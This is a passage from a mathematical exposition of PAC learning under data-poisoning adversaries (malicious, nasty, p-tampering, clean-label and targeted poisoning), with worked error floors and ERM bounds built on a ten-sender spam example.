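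Under nasty noise, the adversary can use the same confusion to force a larger error. Suppose sender 7 has weight 2η. For each example from sender 7, the adversary tosses a fair coin and flips the label on heads. It corrupts each example in the sample with probability 2η × ½ = η, as the definition allows. Each of sender 7's labels is then equally likely to be true or false, and a deterministic hypothesis has a risk of 2η under one of the two possible labelings. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains that two labelings can be 2η apart while a random mixture of them is only η from each, and the adversary labels the data with this mixture.

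For η = 0.1, the two attacks compare as follows:

| | Malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of sender 7 under D | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| Rate of sender 1, true label | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rate of sender 7, true label | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rate of sender 7, false label | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk of a wrong label for sender 7 | 0.111 | 0.2 |

The learner receives the same data in both columns, but the floors differ because different clean distributions could lie behind those data. The malicious adversary adds false examples, and only a coin toss can remove honest examples of sender 7. The nasty adversary turns honest examples of sender 7 into false ones, so each change removes a true label and adds a false one. If sender 7 had weight 0.2 under malicious noise, its true label would arrive at rate 0.18 and its false label at a rate of at most 0.1, so a majority vote would find the correct label.

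Both attacks depend on the adversary being able to concentrate its corruptions on one sender. If it could change only the labels of randomly chosen examples, about 10 percent of sender 7's labels would be false, whatever the sender's weight. Diochnos contrasts malicious noise, which puts a floor on the learner's error, with this kind of label noise, under which learners can reach any desired accuracy at every noise rate below 1/2.

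### Why empirical risk minimization matches the floors

ERM matches both lower bounds, up to a term that vanishes as the sample grows, and the proof is mostly counting. If the adversary corrupts 100 of 1,000 examples, the true labeling disagrees with the sample on at most those 100. ERM picks a hypothesis h with the fewest disagreements, so h also disagrees with the sample on at most 100 examples.

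Under malicious noise, the other 900 examples are independent clean draws from D. In the worst case, all of h's disagreements fall among them, which gives an error rate of 100/900, or η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the adversary chooses which examples survive, so they are no longer a fair sample of D. The proof therefore bounds h's error on the original clean sample S. There, h is wrong on at most 100 of the surviving examples and could be wrong on all 100 that the adversary replaced, for an error rate of at most 200/1,000, or 2η.

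The bound on ERM's error rate on clean examples must still be turned into a bound on its risk. The adversary influences which hypothesis ERM picks, so the error rate on clean examples and the risk have to be close for every hypothesis in H at once. If H has VC dimension d, a sample of order d/ε′² is enough to keep the gap below ε′. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average strays from its expected value. Applied to the 1,024 labelings of the ten senders, it shows that 1,847 examples keep ERM's risk at or below 0.25 with probability 0.9 if a nasty adversary may corrupt at most a tenth of the sample. On clean data, 93 examples were enough for a risk of 0.1 at the same confidence. These guarantees hold even if ERM is not given η.

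### Success as error close to the floor

At a constant corruption rate, these floors rule out PAC learnability under Definition 4 for every class with two hypotheses that agree on at least one input and differ on another. The definition requires both tolerances to shrink polynomially, which is possible only if the corruption rate also shrinks as the sample grows. For instance, if the adversary corrupts √n of n examples, the nasty-noise floor is 2/√n, which is polynomially small.

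Researchers who keep arbitrary corruptions therefore change the criterion of success by fixing η and asking for a learner whose error is close to the minimum the adversary can force. Blanc and colleagues point out that, without limits on running time, a class is learnable to an error proportional to η under either malicious or nasty noise exactly when it is learnable from clean data, which requires a finite VC dimension. The minimum error does not grow with the richness of the class, which affects only the number of examples needed. An adversary that corrupts 1 percent of the data can force an error of about 1 percent under malicious noise and 2 percent under nasty noise, whether the VC dimension is 10 or 10 million. Kearns and Li drew a similar hope from their algorithms, that learning can compensate for errors of any kind if the error rate is kept low.

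Mahloujifar and colleagues object that the impossibility proofs behind this view rely heavily on wrong labels and on a carefully chosen, pathological distribution. In the proofs, D is chosen to suit η, but a real attacker cannot choose the distribution. Blanc raises a related doubt about the single heavy instance, since in practice one could memorize its label. For example, an email provider that got a ninth of its mail from one sender could check by hand whether that sender was a spammer.

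The floor on the risk is only partly due to a pathological construction. Suppose the instances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two candidate labelings are threshold rules with cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.611. They differ on a strip of weight 1/9. A malicious adversary with η = 0.1 can supply random numbers from this strip with false labels, which makes true and false labels equally common there, so the learner can't tell which labeling is correct. The risks of any hypothesis under the two labelings add up to at least 1/9, so one of them is at least 1/18, or about 0.056. A cutoff in the middle of the strip achieves this risk under both labelings. Concentrating the strip's weight on a single instance doubles the floor, because a deterministic hypothesis must give that instance one label, but the floor is already constant for the uniform distribution and one of the simplest hypothesis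 classes.

The point about wrong labels is harder to answer, because the threshold example needs them too. An adversary that had to supply true labels could not carry out the attacks behind either lower bound. Whether the model should allow wrong labels depends on the threat. A spammer who can report messages as "not spam" controls labels, but one who can only send messages does not, because the provider labels them.

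### Hypotheses that answer at random

The floor of η/(1 − η) also depends on the demand that the hypothesis give each instance a fixed label. A *randomized hypothesis* may toss a coin when it receives a test instance. Its risk is then the probability of a mistake over both the test example and the coin. In the two-sender example, a hypothesis that calls sender 7 a spammer half the time has risk ½ × 1/9 = 0.056 under both labelings. No hypothesis can do better under both, because the two risks always add up to at least 1/9. The floor for randomized hypotheses under malicious noise is therefore at least

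½ · η/(1 − η).

Kearns and Li wrote that all their results also held for randomized hypotheses, but this bound is an exception. Blanc recounts that Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied such hypotheses in 1999. They proved the lower bound above, but could approach it only with samples larger than the set of all instances. With a number of examples proportional to d, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic floor, an error of 0.095 for η = 0.1. Whether a learner could reach half the floor with a reasonable sample remained open until April 2026, when Blanc presented one that comes within ε′ of ½ · η/(1 − η) with O(d/ε′²) examples at a fixed confidence level. Randomized hypotheses also lower the nasty-noise floor, by an amount that depends on whether the learner knows the instance distribution.

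The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know which examples are clean. Blanc's solution is a condition on the hypothesis h that has to hold for every c in H. Stated in counts, it is:

expected mistakes of h on the examples that c fits ≤ ½ × number of examples that c does not fit.

The true labeling is one of these c, and the examples it does not fit are all corrupt, so there are at most about ηn of them. Therefore h makes at most ½ηn expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n clean examples, which gives the desired error rate. ERM satisfies the same condition without the factor ½, since its hypothesis makes no more mistakes in total than c does. With 800 examples from sender 1 and 200 from sender 7, where half of the sender 7 examples have each label, each candidate labeling fails to fit 100 examples. For each candidate, the coin-tossing hypothesis makes 50 expected mistakes on the examples that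 candidate fits, which is the most the condition allows.

Blanc uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a suitable h always exists. By the theorem, it is enough to find, for each probability mix of hypotheses c, an h that meets the condition on average. Such an h can be chosen separately for each example. Suppose 60 percent of the mix gives an instance the label 1, and let h predict 1 there with probability q. If the label in the sample is 1, the average condition is 0.6(1 − q) ≤ ½ × 0.4, so q must be at least 2/3. If the label is 0, the condition is 0.4q ≤ ½ × 0.6, so q must be at most 3/4. Any q between 2/3 and 3/4 works for both labels. In general, h has to give the majority label a higher probability than the mix does.

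Majority votes produce this extra lean. Blanc builds h as a random mixture of these votes, each among at most seven hypotheses from H. Their VC dimension is of the same order as H's, so the sample size stays proportional to d.

A learner that could only pick a hypothesis from H at random would do worse than Blanc's learner. Suppose exactly one of the ten senders is known to be a spammer, so that H has ten hypotheses, and let η = 0.1. The learner receives all ten senders equally often, always marked as legitimate. This happens if some sender i is the spammer, D is uniform over the other nine, and the adversary inserts sender i, falsely marked as legitimate, whenever it can. Any random choice from H gives some sender i a probability of at most 1/10. If that sender is the spammer, the learner marks one of the nine legitimate senders as the spammer with probability at least 9/10, which gives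 a risk of 1/9. The average risk is then at least 0.1, compared with the 0.056 that Blanc's learner approaches. A hypothesis that marks every sender as legitimate would have no risk, but H does not contain it.

### Where the coins count

A learner could also toss a coin during training to choose one of the two labelings of senders 1 and 7, and output it as a fixed hypothesis. A test message from sender 7 would then get the wrong label with probability 1/2, just as with a randomized hypothesis, but the two learners are treated differently under Definition 4. The formula Pr[Risk_D(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ counts the learner's coin tosses in the outer probability and the hypothesis's coin tosses in the risk.

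For malicious noise with η = 0.1 and sender 7 at weight 1/9, three learners compare as follows:

| What the learner outputs | Possible risks | Worst average risk | Smallest δ for ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the labeling in which sender 7 is a spammer | 0 or 0.111, depending on the truth | 0.111 | 1 |
| One of the two labelings, chosen by a coin toss in training | 0 or 0.111, depending on the coin | 0.056 | 0.5 |
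| One hypothesis that tosses a coin for each message from sender 7 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Randomness in the hypothesis lowers ε because the risk averages the two possible errors. If the learner instead chooses at random between fixed hypotheses, each hypothesis keeps its own risk, and the randomness appears in the probability of failure. The second and third learners have the same average error, so a user who receives a single message has no reason to prefer either. Someone who deploys the output for a year has reason to prefer the third, because the second may get every message from sender 7 wrong. Even a malicious-noise adversary that knows the learner's internal state cannot know the results of coin tosses that the hypothesis makes only at test time.

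Blanc argues that it is natural to allow randomized hypotheses. The adversary labels the data with a random mixture, so it is odd to require a fixed function from the learner, and a probability is often more useful than a yes or no, as in weather forecasts. Blanc also shows that heavy instances are the only obstacle to turning a randomized hypothesis into a fixed function. The learner can toss the hypothesis's coins in advance, once for each instance, and keep the results. If no instance has weight above p, then with probability at least 1 − δ this raises the risk by at most a constant times √(p ln(1/δ)).

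Suppose that 1,000 equally common senders share the weight of 1/9 that belonged to sender 7, and that the learner tosses a coin to label each one. The expected risk is still 0.056. The risk exceeds 0.06 only if more than 540 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, which happens with a probability of about half a percent. When one sender has the whole weight, a single wrong toss raises the risk above 0.06, so the probability is 50 percent.

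## Adversaries restricted according to the distribution

Mahloujifar and colleagues objected that the attacks behind the error floors need mislabeled examples, and they proposed a smaller class of adversaries that cannot use wrong labels. These adversaries may put an example into the training data only if the clean source could have produced it. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks "defensible", an idea with precedents in cryptography, because the attacker can claim that a poisoned example is genuine if someone later questions it.

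Security researchers have called attacks with correct labels *clean-label* attacks since 2018. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the theory of such attacks back to p-tampering, a model that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody introduced shortly before their 2017 paper with Diochnos. Later work kept the correct labels but changed the attacker's goal. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021), for example, the attacker adds correctly labeled examples to cause mistakes on specific test instances.

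### An adversary class with one part for each D

The *support* of D, written Supp(D), is the set of labeled examples that D produces with positive probability. The adversary may now write only examples in Supp(D). If the labels in D are always correct, the adversary's labels are correct too. The adversary also cannot use an instance that D never produces. Some related models drop this restriction on instances. In *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026), for example, the adversary may add any correctly labeled instance.

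No single set of attacks can express this rule for all distributions at once. Consider an attack that replaces some examples with a message from sender 7, marked as spam. If sender 7 is a spammer, the attack obeys the rule. If sender 7 is legitimate, it breaks the rule. The attack therefore belongs to 𝒜_D for some D and not for others. This is why Definition 4 writes the adversary class as a union of parts, 𝒜 = ⋃𝒜_D, and why its quantifiers read

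for every D in 𝒟, for every A in 𝒜_D.

The set of adversaries that A ranges over depends on D. If A ranged over the union of these sets over all D, the learner would also have to withstand the sender 7 attack when sender 7 is legitimate, which would allow wrong labels again. If A had to obey the rule under every D, the adversary could do little more than repeat examples from the sample or draw new ones from D.

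A smaller 𝒜_D gives the learner fewer attacks to withstand, so the requirement is weaker than the one for arbitrary corruptions. Restricting poison to Supp(D) helps even though the learner doesn't know D and cannot check whether an example lies in its support. In a realizable problem, some hypothesis h* has zero risk under D, so h* agrees with every example in Supp(D), and therefore with every example in the poisoned sample. Such poison may fail to rule out a bad hypothesis, but it can never rule out h*. Malicious or nasty noise can rule out h*, because it may make a fraction η of the sample disagree with the true labeling.

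The rule also limits how an adversary can make two targets look alike, which the method of induced distributions relies on. Suppose two labelings differ only on sender 7. If a poisoned sample could come from either, each of its examples must lie in the support of both distributions, and no example from sender 7 does. The adversary therefore has to remove every example from sender 7. Whether it can depends on who chooses the examples to corrupt.

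### Who picks the examples

In *p-tampering*, the adversary controls each example independently with probability p and replaces those it controls with any members of Supp(D). It chooses replacements in order, so each choice may depend on earlier examples but not on later ones. Without the restriction to Supp(D), this would be malicious noise.

*p-resetting* is a milder form in which the adversary may only keep an example it controls or replace it once with a fresh draw from D. Iddo Bentov, Ariel Gabizon and David Zuckerman studied this kind of interference in 2016, in work on whether Bitcoin's blockchain could be a source of random bits. A miner with a share p of the computing power can discard a block it dislikes but cannot control the next one.

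A *p-budget* adversary itself chooses which examples to replace, up to pn of them, and its replacements must again come from Supp(D). The *strong* version sees each original example before deciding whether to replace it, while the *weak* version must decide before seeing it. A weak adversary's replacement counts against the budget even if it happens to equal the original, because the adversary committed to replacing the example without knowing what it was. Both versions are inspired by cryptography, where an adversary may corrupt participants in a protocol while it runs, and a strong adversary may do so after seeing the message a participant is about to send.

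| Adversary | Who picks the examples | What it knows when it picks | Permitted replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Coin tosses | – | Anything |
| p-tampering | Coin tosses | – | Anything in Supp(D) |
| p-resetting | Coin tosses | – | One fresh draw from D |
| Weak p-budget | The adversary | Earlier examples | Anything in Supp(D) |
| Strong p-budget | The adversary | Earlier examples and the current one | Anything in Supp(D) |
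| Nasty noise | The adversary | The whole sample | Anything |

Under p-tampering, it makes no difference whether the adversary sees the original example. Once the coin flip puts an example under the adversary's control, the original is simply a draw from D, so an adversary that has not seen it can draw another example from D and treat that as the original. Under a p-budget adversary, whether a problem is learnable can depend on whether the adversary sees the original examples.

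### When every consistent hypothesis is good

The positive results of Mahloujifar and colleagues assume slightly more than PAC learnability. They call a realizable problem *special* (ε, δ)-PAC learnable if, for every D in 𝒟 and every n,

Pr[ some h in H fits all of S but has Risk_D(h) > ε(n) ] ≤ δ(n), where S ← Dⁿ.

The version for poisoned data replaces S with Ŝ and requires the inequality to hold for every adversary A in 𝒜_D. This condition does not refer to a learner. Except with probability δ(n), every hypothesis that fits the sample is good, so the learner may output any of them, as ERM does on a realizable problem.

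The condition often holds. The expression |H|e^(−εm) from the first section bounds this probability, and the general theorem of Blumer and colleagues covers every class with finite VC dimension. In the example of the ten senders, a hypothesis that fits the sample can be wrong only about senders that never appeared, so once all ten have appeared, only the true labeling fits.

A problem can be PAC learnable without meeting the condition. Suppose the instances are the natural numbers and H contains every labeling of them, but the true labeling is either all 0 or all 1. The problem is PAC learnable because a single example reveals the true labeling. But for any sample size, D can spread its weight so thinly that the sample misses most numbers, and H then contains a hypothesis that fits the sample and mislabels every number outside it. Correctly labeled poison does not prevent learning here, since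 any one example still reveals the true labeling, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for learning under such poisoning.

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) found in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* that an adversary who reads the sample and then adds only correctly labeled examples can still force an average error of 1/4 on an algorithm that has near-optimal error on clean data. ERM keeps its standard guarantee under the same attack.

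### Weak attackers only shrink the sample

Theorem 21 of Mahloujifar and colleagues says that if a realizable problem is special (ε(n), δ(n))-PAC learnable, then under weak p-budget attacks it is special PAC learnable with

ε((1 − p)n) and δ((1 − p)n).

For any p below 1, the attack does no more harm than throwing away a fraction p of a clean sample.

The proof treats the adversary as deterministic, since randomness does not help it. Its decision to replace or spare example i then depends only on examples 1 to i − 1. Example i is independent of those, so if the adversary spares it, it is still distributed according to D.

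Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the first (1 − p)n examples that the adversary leaves unchanged. There are always that many, because the budget is pn. Given the values of W₁ to W_{i−1} and the position of W_i, the example in that position is a fresh draw from D. So the W's are distributed like (1 − p)n independent draws from D. Similarly, a roulette player who decides before each spin whether to sit it out cannot improve the odds on the spins they play.

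The last step uses the special condition. A hypothesis that fits the whole poisoned sample must fit the W's, which are part of it. If no bad hypothesis fits the W's, none fits the poisoned sample either, and therefore

Pr[a bad hypothesis fits Ŝ] ≤ Pr[a bad hypothesis fits the W's] ≤ δ((1 − p)n).

The support rule guarantees that h* is consistent with Ŝ, so the learner has a hypothesis to output. Without the rule, one wrong label could leave no consistent hypothesis, or only bad ones.

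This argument holds whatever examples the adversary substitutes, as long as they stay in the support. The replacements can only add constraints that h* satisfies, so they may be useless to the learner but cannot mislead it. The adversary can therefore do harm only by removing examples, and a weak adversary chooses which ones to remove without seeing them.

Reducing the effective sample size from n to (1 − p)n does not affect PAC learnability in the strict sense. If ε(n) is at most n^(−a), then ε((1 − p)n) is at most (1 − p)^(−a) · n^(−a), which is larger than the original bound by a constant factor. With p = 0.9, a learner needs ten times as much data to get the same bound.

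### From a budget to coin tosses

Theorem 22 carries this over to p-tampering. There, coin tosses pick the examples, so the choice again has nothing to do with their content. The only new difficulty is that the number of heads varies and may exceed pn. Hoeffding's inequality says that more than (p + q)n heads come up with probability at most e^(−2nq²), for any margin q above 0. In all other cases the attack stays within a weak budget of p + q, and Theorem 21 applies. For any q below 1 − p, the problem is therefore special PAC learnable under p-tampering with

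error ε((1 − p − q)n) and failure probability δ((1 − p − q)n) + e^(−2nq²).

Under p-tampering, learning remains possible at every constant rate below 1, whereas malicious noise can make it impossible at a rate of 1/2. At that rate, a malicious adversary can supply a random instance with the wrong label whenever it has control. Every instance then appears with each label equally often, so the data contain no information about the correct labels.

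The choice of q matters in small samples. In the example of ten senders with uniform weights, let p = 0.2 and n = 200, where failure means that some hypothesis with nonzero risk fits the data. With q = 0.1, the Hoeffding term alone is 0.018. With q = 0.2, it falls to about 10⁻⁷, but only 120 clean draws remain, and the total bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. A direct calculation gives a smaller bound than either. Each example is an untouched message from a particular sender with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so that sender has no untouched message with probability 0.92²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Over ten senders, the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶.

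### Erasing one sender

Strong p-budget attackers can defeat learning without a single wrong label. This is Theorem 23, and its construction fits the running example. For a given p, take k = ⌈2/p⌉ equally common instances, with every labeling allowed. For p = 0.2 this gives k = 10. Consider two labelings:

- under c₀, all ten senders are legitimate,
- under c₁, sender 10 is a spammer and the other nine are legitimate.

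The attacker sees the examples as they arrive and replaces each message from sender 10 with a message from sender 9, marked as legitimate. The replacement example lies in the support under both labelings. The attacker stops only if it uses up its budget of pn replacements.

Sender 10 appears n/k times on average, which is at most half the budget. By Chernoff's bound, the budget runs out with probability at most e^(−n/(3k)). Otherwise, the learner receives a sample without sender 10, which has the same distribution under c₀ and c₁, so it can only guess between them. A wrong guess has a risk of 1/k.

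The written proof contains a slip here. Its rule replaces every example of the rare instance, whatever the label, but according to a later remark, the attacker does nothing when c₀ is true. In that case the samples under the two labelings would differ. Under c₀, sender 10 would appear about 20 times in a sample of 200, always marked as legitimate. A learner could then call sender 10 a spammer exactly when no message marks it as legitimate, and it would be wrong only if sender 10 were missing by chance under c₀, which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The attacker therefore has to erase sender 10 under both labelings, and with this correction the theorem holds. The budget may still run out, but with the same small probability under each labeling, because sender 10 is equally common under both.

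For p = 0.2, k = 10 and n = 200, the weak and the strong attacker may each replace up to 40 examples.

| | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples replaced | 40, chosen blindly | About 20, all from sender 10 |
| Original messages from sender 10 that survive | 16 on average | Almost always none |
| Chance that none survives | Below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Above 0.998 |
| Chance that ERM's hypothesis has any error | Below 10⁻⁶ | At least 0.499 under c₀ or c₁ |

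The weak attacker leaves 160 clean draws. A given sender is missing from all of them with probability 0.9¹⁶⁰, so the probability that any of the ten senders is missing is at most 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The probability that the strong attacker runs out of replacements is at most 0.0013 by Chernoff's bound, and its exact value is about 7 in a million. The strong attacker does its damage with half as many replacements as the weak one.

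The last entry for the strong attacker holds for every learner, not just ERM. A learner's probabilities of labeling sender 10 correctly under c₀ and under c₁ sum to at most 1.0013, so it fails with probability at least 0.499 under one of the two labelings. No learner can have both ε below 0.1 and δ below 0.499, and this limit on δ approaches 1/2 for larger samples. Mahloujifar and colleagues use average errors instead and reach a looser conclusion, that either the error or the failure probability must be at least proportional to p.

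For this attack, the adversary only needs to see each example before deciding whether to replace it, and to keep count of its replacements. It doesn't need to know later examples.

### How high the floor is

The construction uses a sender with weight p/2 to leave a margin in the budget, but the margin can be much smaller. If D may have any weights and sender 10 has weight 0.19, a budget of 0.2 still suffices with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The error floor for hypotheses with fixed labels is therefore p.

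Mahloujifar and colleagues asked whether an upper bound matches their theorem. For classes with finite VC dimension, the counting argument from the previous section gives one. ERM outputs a hypothesis h that makes no mistakes on the poisoned sample, since h* makes none. On the original sample, h can be wrong only on the examples the attacker replaced, at most a fraction p of the sample. Its risk is therefore at most p plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows.

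Nasty noise at the same rate has an error floor of 2p. Requiring correct labels halves the floor for a selective attacker and leaves no floor when the attacker cannot select. Under the support rule, a selective attacker can still remove correctly labelled examples but cannot add mislabelled ones.

Theorem 23 also shows that a poisoned sample may not pass as genuine even when every example in it does, because the support rule restricts which examples appear but not how often. A learner that knows the weights can notice that sender 10 is missing, though it still has to guess the label.

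Removing training examples can do more harm when combined with an attack at test time. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019), an attacker deletes a fraction 1/n¹⁰ of the training data for a class of VC dimension at most n. A second attack that alters the test instances can then push the error close to 1. The risk in Definition 4 does not include that damage because it is averaged over unaltered test examples.

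### What tampering does to the failure probability

Theorem 22 does not say that p-tampering is harmless. Corollary 3 in the same paper shows that it raises the failure probability of every deterministic learner that sometimes fails. If the learner's risk reaches ε with probability δ on clean data, then a p-tampering attack can raise this probability to

δ + p(δ − δ²)/(1 − p + pδ) = δ/(1 − p + pδ).

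For p = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.82, or about 0.122. For p-resetting, the corresponding value is (1 + p)δ/(1 + pδ), which is about 0.118. (The stated bounds also subtract e^(−n) and count a risk of 0.99ε as a failure, which is the price of an attack that runs in polynomial time.)

The attack keeps track of F, the probability that the learner will fail given the examples fixed so far. When the adversary gets control of an example, it takes a candidate drawn from D and works out F′, the value that F would have if this candidate stayed. It rejects the candidate with probability

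(1 − F′)/(2 − p − (1 − p)F)

and draws another, until it keeps one. Candidates that bring the learner closer to failure are more likely to survive. Counting also the cases in which the adversary has no control, the probability of each possible next example changes by a factor of

(1 − p + pF′)/(1 − p + pF).

Over the whole sample these factors multiply, and each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 1/(1 − p + pδ) for a sample on which the learner fails and (1 − p)/(1 − p + pδ) for one on which it succeeds. The result is the same as drawing complete clean samples, discarding each successful one with probability p, and using the first sample that isn't discarded. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, failures keep their weight of 0.1 and successes shrink from 0.9 to 0.72, so failures make up 0.1/0.82, or about 12%, of the total.

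This formula requires a deterministic learner, because each sample must lead either to failure or to success. For a randomized learner, the adversary's gain from tampering depends on how much the learner's chance of failure varies between samples. If the learner ignores the data, that chance is the same for every sample, so tampering has no effect.

The corollary is compatible with Theorem 22 because the failure probability grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 for p = 0.2. If δ(n) shrinks polynomially or exponentially on clean data, it still does so after this attack. An attack built for one problem can achieve a much larger factor. For the ten senders and n = 200, a p-tampering adversary that always writes sender 9 raises the chance that sender 10 is missing from 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of about 80. This probability is still exponentially small in n, as the theorem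 requires.

### Attacks that use the whole sample

The attack from *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, which replaces about √n examples, at first seems harder to reconcile with Theorem 22 because it also uses only correct labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks *plausible*.

The attack rests on a fact about high-dimensional probability called *concentration of measure*. Consider all samples on which the learner fails, and suppose that a clean sample is one of them with probability δ. An inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand implies that most other samples are only a few replacements away from this set. A clean sample lies within b replacements of a failing one with probability at least

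1 − e^(−b²/n)/δ.

The attacker reads the entire sample, looks for a failing sample within its budget, and substitutes the examples in which the two differ. To bring the learner's chance of success down to γ, it needs a budget of

b = √(n ln(1/(δγ))).

With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1, an adversary who can replace 263 examples can reduce the learner's chance of success from 90 percent to at most 1 percent. If only the average number of replacements is limited, an average of √(n ln(1/δ)/2), or about 107, is enough to make the learner fail every time.

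Under p-tampering with p = 0.2, the adversary controls about 2,000 of the 10,000 examples, yet the general attack of Corollary 3 raises the failure probability only from 0.1 to 0.122. The 263 replacements have a larger effect because the attacker chooses them after reading the whole sample. This puts the attack outside both classes that Theorems 21 and 22 cover. Because the attacker used the examples' contents to decide which to leave unchanged, those that remain are no longer independent draws, and the step in the proof of Theorem 21 that requires independence fails.

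The attack also has less effect on learnability than its success rate suggests. It makes the learner's risk exceed an ε that it previously exceeded only occasionally, but this does not determine how far above ε the risk rises. For ERM and a class of finite VC dimension, the argument for the upper bound still applies. After b replacements, the risk is at most b/n plus the usual gap between the error rate on a clean sample and the risk. For a million examples with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, b/n is about 0.0026. Both terms shrink roughly like 1/√n, so such a class remains PAC learnable against this attacker, with a slower rate ε(n).

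If the learner's failure probability is already exponentially small, the formula requires a budget proportional to n. For ERM on the ten equally common senders, δ is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ at n = 200, and the general formula gives 69 replacements to reach γ = 0.01. The attack of Theorem 23 needs about 20 because it exploits the structure of the problem. As n grows, √n replacements are too few for either attack, since erasing even one sender means replacing about a tenth of the sample.

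### When no hypothesis is perfect

Theorems 21 and 22 assume realizability, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open in which settings their results extend beyond it. Without realizability, the requirement has to change from a small risk to a risk close to that of the best hypothesis in H, and the proofs fail for two separate reasons.

The first is that the support may contain wrong labels. If D gives each message the wrong label with probability 0.01, every sender appears with both labels in Supp(D), so the rule no longer stops the adversary from writing false ones. With p = 0.2, a p-tampering adversary can raise the share of wrong labels from 1 percent to almost 21 percent, and it can direct them all at one sender, much as in malicious noise. The rule makes no distinction between an example that D produces once in a million draws and one that D produces every time. A p-resetting adversary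 cannot do this, because it must accept whatever D supplies. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that it can raise a share ε of wrong labels only to (1 + p)ε, which is 1.2 percent here.

The second problem arises even when all labels are correct. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, h₁, which is wrong only about sender 2, and h₂, which is wrong only about sender 1. The better choice is the one that errs on the rarer sender, so the learner needs to know the frequencies, which the adversary can distort with correct examples. Let senders 1 and 2 have weights 0.3 and 0.2, or the reverse, and let sender 3 have the remaining 0.5. With p = 0.2, the untouched examples contain the two senders at rates 0.24 and 0.16. The adversary adds examples of the rarer one at rate 0.08, which brings it up to 0.24, and uses the rest of its share for examples of sender 3. The poisoned data are then the same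 in both cases. A learner that must output h₁ or h₂ therefore picks the worse one with probability at least 1/2 in one of the cases, and its risk is then 0.3 instead of 0.2.

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) uses a similar pair of hypotheses for an adversary that sees the sample and adds a fraction γ of correctly labeled examples. In the realizable case, this adversary has little effect because, for every bad hypothesis, the sample still contains an example that contradicts it. Without realizability, the adversary prevents learning even for nearly trivial classes. In the example with three senders, a learner that may output a hypothesis outside H avoids this failure, because the data contain every sender's correct label and the learner can memorize them.

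## Adversaries that know the test example

So far, the definition has judged a learner by its risk, which is an average over all test examples. But an adversary usually cares about one decision. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can tamper with the bank's training data. The applicant knows which application they want approved and doesn't care how often the bank misjudges other people. To model this, the definition should give the adversary the test example before it poisons the data, an attack called *targeted poisoning*.

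### What changes in the statement

The second half of Definition 4 covers this case. The attack A now receives a test example d = (x, y) together with the sample, and the learner has to keep its average error on d small:

Err(d) = E[ Loss(h(x), y) ], where S ← Dⁿ, Ŝ ← A(d, S) and h ← L(Ŝ).

Success now means that h(x) = y, rather than that h has risk at most ε. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so ε is not needed, and Mahloujifar and colleagues note that it disappears when the target is fixed in advance. With the 0-1 loss, Err(d) is the probability of failure on d and plays the role of δ.

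They used this half of the definition to state attacks. A p-tampering adversary that knows d can raise the probability that a deterministic classifier errs on d. The increase follows the same formula that the previous section gave for the probability of high risk.

A definition of learnability can't require a small Err(d) for every d. Even without an attack, the sample may lack a rare sender, and the learner must then guess. Later definitions therefore draw the target from D. Gao and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the learner's coins,

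E_(x,y)←D [ sup over permitted Ŝ of Loss(h(x), y) ] ≤ ε, where h = L(Ŝ).

Here ε has returned with a new meaning. It bounds the total weight of the test examples on which some permitted corruption makes the learner err. The untargeted requirement contains the same two operations in the opposite order:

sup over permitted Ŝ of E_(x,y)←D [ Loss(h(x), y) ] ≤ ε.

The targeted quantity is at least as large, because the adversary may pick a different Ŝ for each test example. Hanneke and colleagues combine ε and δ into one number, the probability over the sample and the test example that the adversary can force a mistake. The *targeted error* below is this probability.

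### Mistakes that follow the target

Suppose the ten email senders are equally common, every labeling is possible, and the adversary may corrupt 60 of 1,000 training examples. ERM gives each sender the label that most of its training examples have. Each sender appears about 100 times, so the adversary has to relabel just over 50 examples to reverse one sender's label. With 60, it can do this to one sender but not two, so ERM's hypothesis almost certainly has a risk of at most 0.1, whatever the adversary does.

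An adversary that knows which sender the test message comes from uses its budget on that sender. It succeeds about 98 percent of the time, and fails only when that sender appears more than about 120 times in the sample. The targeted error is therefore 0.98, even though each poisoned sample produces a hypothesis that is wrong about only one sender.

The adversary can apply the coin-tossing attack used to prove the lower bound on error under nasty noise to the target's examples. This takes about 50 corruptions and leaves no information about the target's label. In large samples, the adversary's budget is almost always enough for this attack, so every learner has a targeted error of at least 1/2 under some labeling.

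### When the corrupted share vanishes

The adversary in this example controls a fixed share of the data. If it can instead replace only b of n examples, where b/n tends to zero as n grows, the majority-vote learner of Gao and colleagues can still learn every PAC learnable class, even if the adversary sees the learner's random bits.

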